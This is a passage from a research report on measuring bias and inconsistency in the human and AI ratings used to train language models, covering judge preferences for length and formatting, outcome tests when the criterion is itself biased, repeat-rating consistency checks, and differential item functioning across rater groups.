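| GPT-4o | +10 | −4 |

The judges showed almost no preference for either position when given two identical responses. When the shorter version was cut off partway, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. So even the judges that penalized padding favored a longer response when the extra length added content.

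Formatting can make a text easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to set a reliable standard, since the 57% could easily be off by 10 points or more. Other people may like formatting more than these two did, as visitors to LMArena do. Matching human choices also wouldn't show that a judge is unbiased, because people may overvalue formatting too.

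### Testing the rater's state

An experimenter can also vary raters' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stress and fatigue make raters prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support, and that this preference could pass into models trained on their labels. This hypothesis is untested, and the evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from people who moderate violent or abusive content, not from people who compare chatbot responses.

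They make five predictions. One is that raters will prefer such support more strongly the longer they are exposed to distressing content. Only a company with records for each rater could check this. Another is that the effect on models will be greatest for prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest for neutral questions. A third is that affected models will offer more validation relative to practical advice.

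Their planned pilot study would check whether software can reliably measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings. It would give 200 prompts to three versions of the open model Tulu 3, taken from successive stages of training. The pilot would not test the hypothesis, because no human rater's stress varies between these versions. AI ratings from GPT-4o influenced the two later versions, so a difference might reflect GPT-4o's preferences or other changes in the training data.

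Testing the hypothesis itself would require an experiment on raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review. A developer could run a milder test by randomizing the order of pairs within each shift, so that every pair is equally likely to come early or late. If endorsing responses won more often late in the shift, the cause would be something that changes during the shift, such as fatigue or the content raters had already seen. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points would take about 4,400 early labels and 4,400 late ones. Including pairs with known answers would show whether raters had started to favor agreement or were making more mistakes of all kinds.

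## When no later fact shows which response was better

Outcome tests compare raters' choices with a criterion, so a biased criterion can make the result wrong. Gaebler and Goel say their test requires unbiased outcomes, and they think police probably record contraband accurately. Many ratings can't be checked against such a record, because they concern tone, harm, politics or moral advice.

A criterion can be missing for several reasons. The fact may exist but be hard to find, as with a rare side effect of a drug. The only check may be another person's judgment, such as whether a reply to a grieving user was tactful. Raters may disagree about values, with some preferring frankness and others comfort. Or a rater may have no settled view and respond only because the form requires an answer.

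### Facts that are expensive to check

The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of people who judge a model's code by reading it and cannot tell whether it will run. Outcome tests still work here because a developer only needs to check a random sample. The worked example of the robust test used 1,000 checked pairs, and a larger dataset would not need more. If the deciding fact emerges only later, ratings given in hindsight may help.

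Cheaper checks make more mistakes. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, describe such mistakes with two rates. Let α be the chance that a check marks a wrong response as right, and β the chance that it marks a right response as wrong. Then

measured share right = (1 − β) × true share + α × (1 − true share)

In the worked example, endorsing winners were right 63% of the time and disputing winners 75%. If both error rates are 10%, the measured figures become 61% and 70%. The gap shrinks by a fifth, so the analyst needs about 1.6 times as many pairs, but the gap still has the correct sign.

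### A check that shares the raters' bias

The result changes if the check is more lenient toward one trait. Suppose an expert recognizes every true endorsement but also accepts some false ones, because the expert likes agreement too. Each time the expert accepts a false endorsement, they also mark a correct disputing response as wrong. The table applies this check to the same raters, whose 40% threshold favors agreement.

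| False endorsements the expert accepts | Endorsing winners marked right | Disputing winners marked right | Ordinary outcome test | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 75% | Favors agreement | Favors agreement |
| 10% | 67% | 67% | No bias | Inconclusive |
| 20% | 71% | 60% | Too hard on agreement | Inconclusive |

If the expert accepts one false endorsement in ten, the biased dataset passes the test. Restricting the test to borderline cases does not help. Of the endorsing responses that rater C accepted and rater B rejected, 45% were right, but this expert would mark 50.5% of them as right. An expert with the same information and the same 40% threshold as the raters would confirm every label.

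Raters and experts may well resemble each other. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI selected its data labelers partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. This makes later agreement between the two groups weaker evidence that the labels were right, though it doesn't show that the groups shared a bias.

Asking the expert a narrower question may not remove the bias. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo showed raters some responses that the same model had written for a different request. These responses were irrelevant but no less factual. Raters also reported more factual errors in them, because their low opinion of the whole response affected how they judged its facts.

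A developer could hide the user's message and show the expert only the factual claim. The expert then cannot reward agreement with the user, though they may share the user's false belief. This doesn't work for judging tact, which depends on what the user said.

### Arrests and offenses

Research on criminal justice has long faced the same problem. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether police arrested the defendant again. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses.

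This could change the result of an outcome test. In the earlier example with two judges, police rearrested 30% of borderline white defendants and 20% of borderline Black defendants, which suggested a stricter standard for Black defendants. If police catch 75% of white offenders and 50% of Black offenders, then 40% of each group actually offended and the judges used the same standard for both groups. If the catch rates are reversed, 60% of the white defendants and 27% of the Black defendants offended, and the bias is larger than it looked.

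The direction of the error is hard to guess. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. For murder and rape, arrest rates were similar for white and Black offenders within the same state. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests in places with a larger share of Black offenders. The data don't include crimes that nobody reported.

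Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova propose calculating how large the error would have to be to overturn a finding. They applied this to COMPAS, a risk score used by courts in Broward County, Florida. They supposed that an extra 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, which would make white and Black defendants' reoffending rates equal. Under most assumptions about which defendants these were, the racial gaps in the score's error rates were larger than those calculated from arrests.

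An analyst of ratings can report a similar breaking point, which is 10% in the example with the lenient expert. The developer can then give the expert some endorsements already known to be false and see whether the expert accepts close to one in ten.

Statistical corrections need similar care. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) points out that many methods for noisy labels assume the errors are constrained, for example random, which rules out biases that people share. Adding information can even make predictions worse. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) compare two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, because police there catch a larger share of offenses. A model that uses neighborhood to predict arrests will still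 rate that person as the higher risk.

Jung and colleagues' method, which controls only for predicted quality, could go wrong in this way. If an expert who likes agreement supplied the verdicts used to train the prediction model, the model may predict higher quality for responses that agree. The raters' own lean toward agreement would then look justified in the regression.

The decision can also change the error rates. Guerdan and colleagues reanalyzed data on a medical program that used high costs as a sign of need. Among patients without high need, 64% of those in the program and 37% of those outside it had high costs, perhaps because closer supervision raised costs. Similarly, an expert who knows which response the rater picked may be reluctant to overrule the rater, so the expert should judge each pair without seeing the rater's choice.

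### Labels without a settled preference

If no fact could settle which response is better, the label can at most record what the rater wants. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first ask whether it does. They distinguish four types of answer, which this report illustrates with scores that PRISM participants gave to the same response on different occasions.

| Type | What the rater does | Example, on a scale of 1 to 100 | Suggested treatment |
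|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a view | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misreads the response or the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | Fix the task or screen raters |
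| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, perhaps still unsettled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Train on it and represent differences |

The term non-attitude comes from research on public opinion. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random from one survey to the next.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose several consistency tests. Asking a rater the same question later can reveal non-attitudes, and asking it in different words can reveal constructed preferences. Swapping the order of two responses shows whether a rater is choosing carelessly by position. Asking related questions shows whether the rater has a coherent view on a subject.

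Having people judge each pair of responses twice doesn't show whether they lean toward one response in every pair or have firm views on some pairs and guess on the rest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, this figure would result if people picked the response they lean toward 80% of the time, or if they had a firm view on 36% of pairs and guessed on the others. Even four judgments of each pair would barely separate the two explanations, since all four would match in 41% of pairs under the first and 44% under the second.

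### What the consistency tests found

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs among 683, or 20%, while a wider search with the same similarity cutoff gave 55%. The responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs, so some of the differences in score may have been justified.

The strictest comparison required the same prompt, response and model, which left 44 cases. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference. These numbers don't show how common each type is in PRISM, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. The classification also depended on their view of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content.

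PluriHarms contains ratings from 100 people of how harmful it would be to answer each of 150 requests. Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of requests that a single researcher had judged equivalent except for wording. The same person's ratings of the two wordings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. In two of the pairs, these differences canceled out, and both wordings had almost the same average rating. The third pair asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and its averages were 80 and 65. The wording may have shifted people's judgments in a consistent direction, or people may have seen a real difference between the requests that the researcher missed.

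The study's figures of 13.2 points and 18.6%, mentioned earlier, come from another measure, which doesn't use repeated or reworded questions. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / expected variance in random sets of the rater's scores

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only half that gap, or 6.6 points.

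The figure of 18.6% for flipped majority verdicts appears to combine two counts. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%, and using only the less consistent raters changed it on 11. PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline requests, where a small change in the panel can flip the verdict. Without a comparison with randomly chosen halves, it is unclear how many flips are due to inconsistency.

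### Consistent raters can still be biased

A low inconsistency score does not necessarily mean a better rater, because a theme can include both mild and serious requests. A rater who gives every request about self-harm a 90 counts as more consistent than one who gives 20 to a question about prevention and 90 to a question about methods, though the second rater may have read more carefully.

The choice of measure matters because more inconsistent raters tended to give lower average harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). Dropping them would therefore remove many of the more permissive raters and leave labels that reflect a stricter view of harm. The dropped raters would not come mainly from one demographic group, since age, politics, education and other recorded traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

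Repeating exactly the same question keeps careful distinctions from being counted as inconsistency, but a rater with a steady bias will still pass the test. Suppose half the raters like agreement, pick the endorsing response in 70% of pairs and always repeat their choices, while the other half guess. Overall, the raters pick the endorsing response 60% of the time. If the developer removes the guessers, that share rises to 70%, and the endorsing response's lead in the reward model's scores rises from 0.41 to 0.85. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid label.

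Agreement between raters has a similar weakness. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine language models to rate hateful comments on several scales. On the violence scale, the models' agreement was 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the steps between answers did not always get harder as the answers became more extreme, so the scale did not work as intended.

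Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats for each rater. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But with 20 repeats, an agreement rate of 68% has a standard error of about 10 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish the rater from someone guessing between two options. Small sets of repeats are therefore more useful for judging a whole dataset than for dismissing individual raters.

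### Groups that read "helpful" differently

Two raters can both pass every consistency test even if one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Differential item functioning, a method from educational testing, can reveal such differences between groups. An exam question functions differently if students in one group are more likely to answer it correctly than students of equal ability in another.

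For ratings, the method often starts from a Rasch model, which places responses, questions and raters on one scale. For yes-or-no questions, it can take the form

log-odds of yes = quality of the response − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater

If one group is simply stricter, its log-odds should be lower by the same amount on every question. Suppose two groups answer four questions about the same endorsing responses:

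| Question | Group 1 says yes | Group 2 says yes | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it clear? | 73% | 62% | −0.5 |
| Is it on topic? | 62% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Is it complete? | 50% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Is it helpful? | 62% | 73% | +0.5 |

Group 2 is stricter on the first three questions. If it had been equally strict about helpfulness, it would have called 50% of the responses helpful, not 73%. Its members may count emotional support as part of helpfulness. The developer could ask them what they understood by "helpful", then replace that question with separate ones about information and support.

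*Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) used the method on a survey about AI agents in online dating. Two of the survey's seven questions worked differently in the two language versions. People who took the English version were more open to other people's agents, but this difference appeared only after the analysis allowed for those two questions. The questions behind the main gap between men and women worked the same way for both sexes, so that gap reflected a real difference in attitudes.

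The method needs some questions, known as anchors, that work the same way for every group. If Group 2 favored endorsing responses on all four questions, the preference would wrongly show up as leniency in the model. Finding anchors can be hard. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of mathematics problems for AI models in different languages. It used the 63 problems with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors and tested the other 187. Depending on the language, between 34% and 63% of those worked differently from their English versions.

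Even with good anchors, the method cannot identify which group is biased. Anwar and Fang's comparison of state troopers has the same limit. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that people of different ages and personalities used questions about hate speech differently, but cautioned that this did not directly show how their beliefs differed. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) assumed no correct labels and so interpreted a rater's Rasch score as a tendency to find hate speech, not an ability to recognize it.

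### The case for keeping disagreement

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) created the *PluriHarms* dataset to study disagreement, which they regard as information about people's values. Raters who had experienced more online abuse tended to rate harm higher, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to rate it lower. Safety models predicted people's ratings better when adapted to individual raters.

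Expertise does not always remove such differences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that certified mental-health experts disagreed because they followed coherent but different clinical approaches. An average of their ratings may represent none of those approaches, and if a developer used one expert's ratings as the criterion, raters who followed another approach would look biased.

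Discarding disagreement also removes data on contested questions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) leaves out tasks on which the raters' preference is too uncertain, so a reward model trained on it learns little about such questions. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) found that a popular reward model predicted people's preferences significantly less accurately on subjective examples, where several responses can be acceptable.

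Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a developer can represent different preferences only if raters have them. Suppose endorsing responses win 60% of comparisons on a moral question. It may be that 60% of raters always prefer endorsement and 40% always oppose it, or that every rater picks endorsement 60% of the time, depending on what comes to mind. Only the first case would justify giving different users different answers. Distinguishing the two requires a second round of ratings, in which raters would repeat their choices 100% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second.

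The PluriHarms results are consistent with both views. Raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Li and colleagues argue that traits could never explain much, because most of the variation is between requests. Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect stable values that the recorded traits do not capture, and some may be noise. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the data cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from each.

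If the disagreement is stable, an outcome test cannot show whether 60% is too high. A developer can still look for double standards with a trait-swap test, for example by changing the political party that a response criticizes. Someone who calls blunt criticism of one party harmful and equally blunt criticism of another acceptable may be applying two standards, whatever the right standard is. But the test requires the two criticisms to be equally fair and serious, and the only way to check that may again be another person's judgment.
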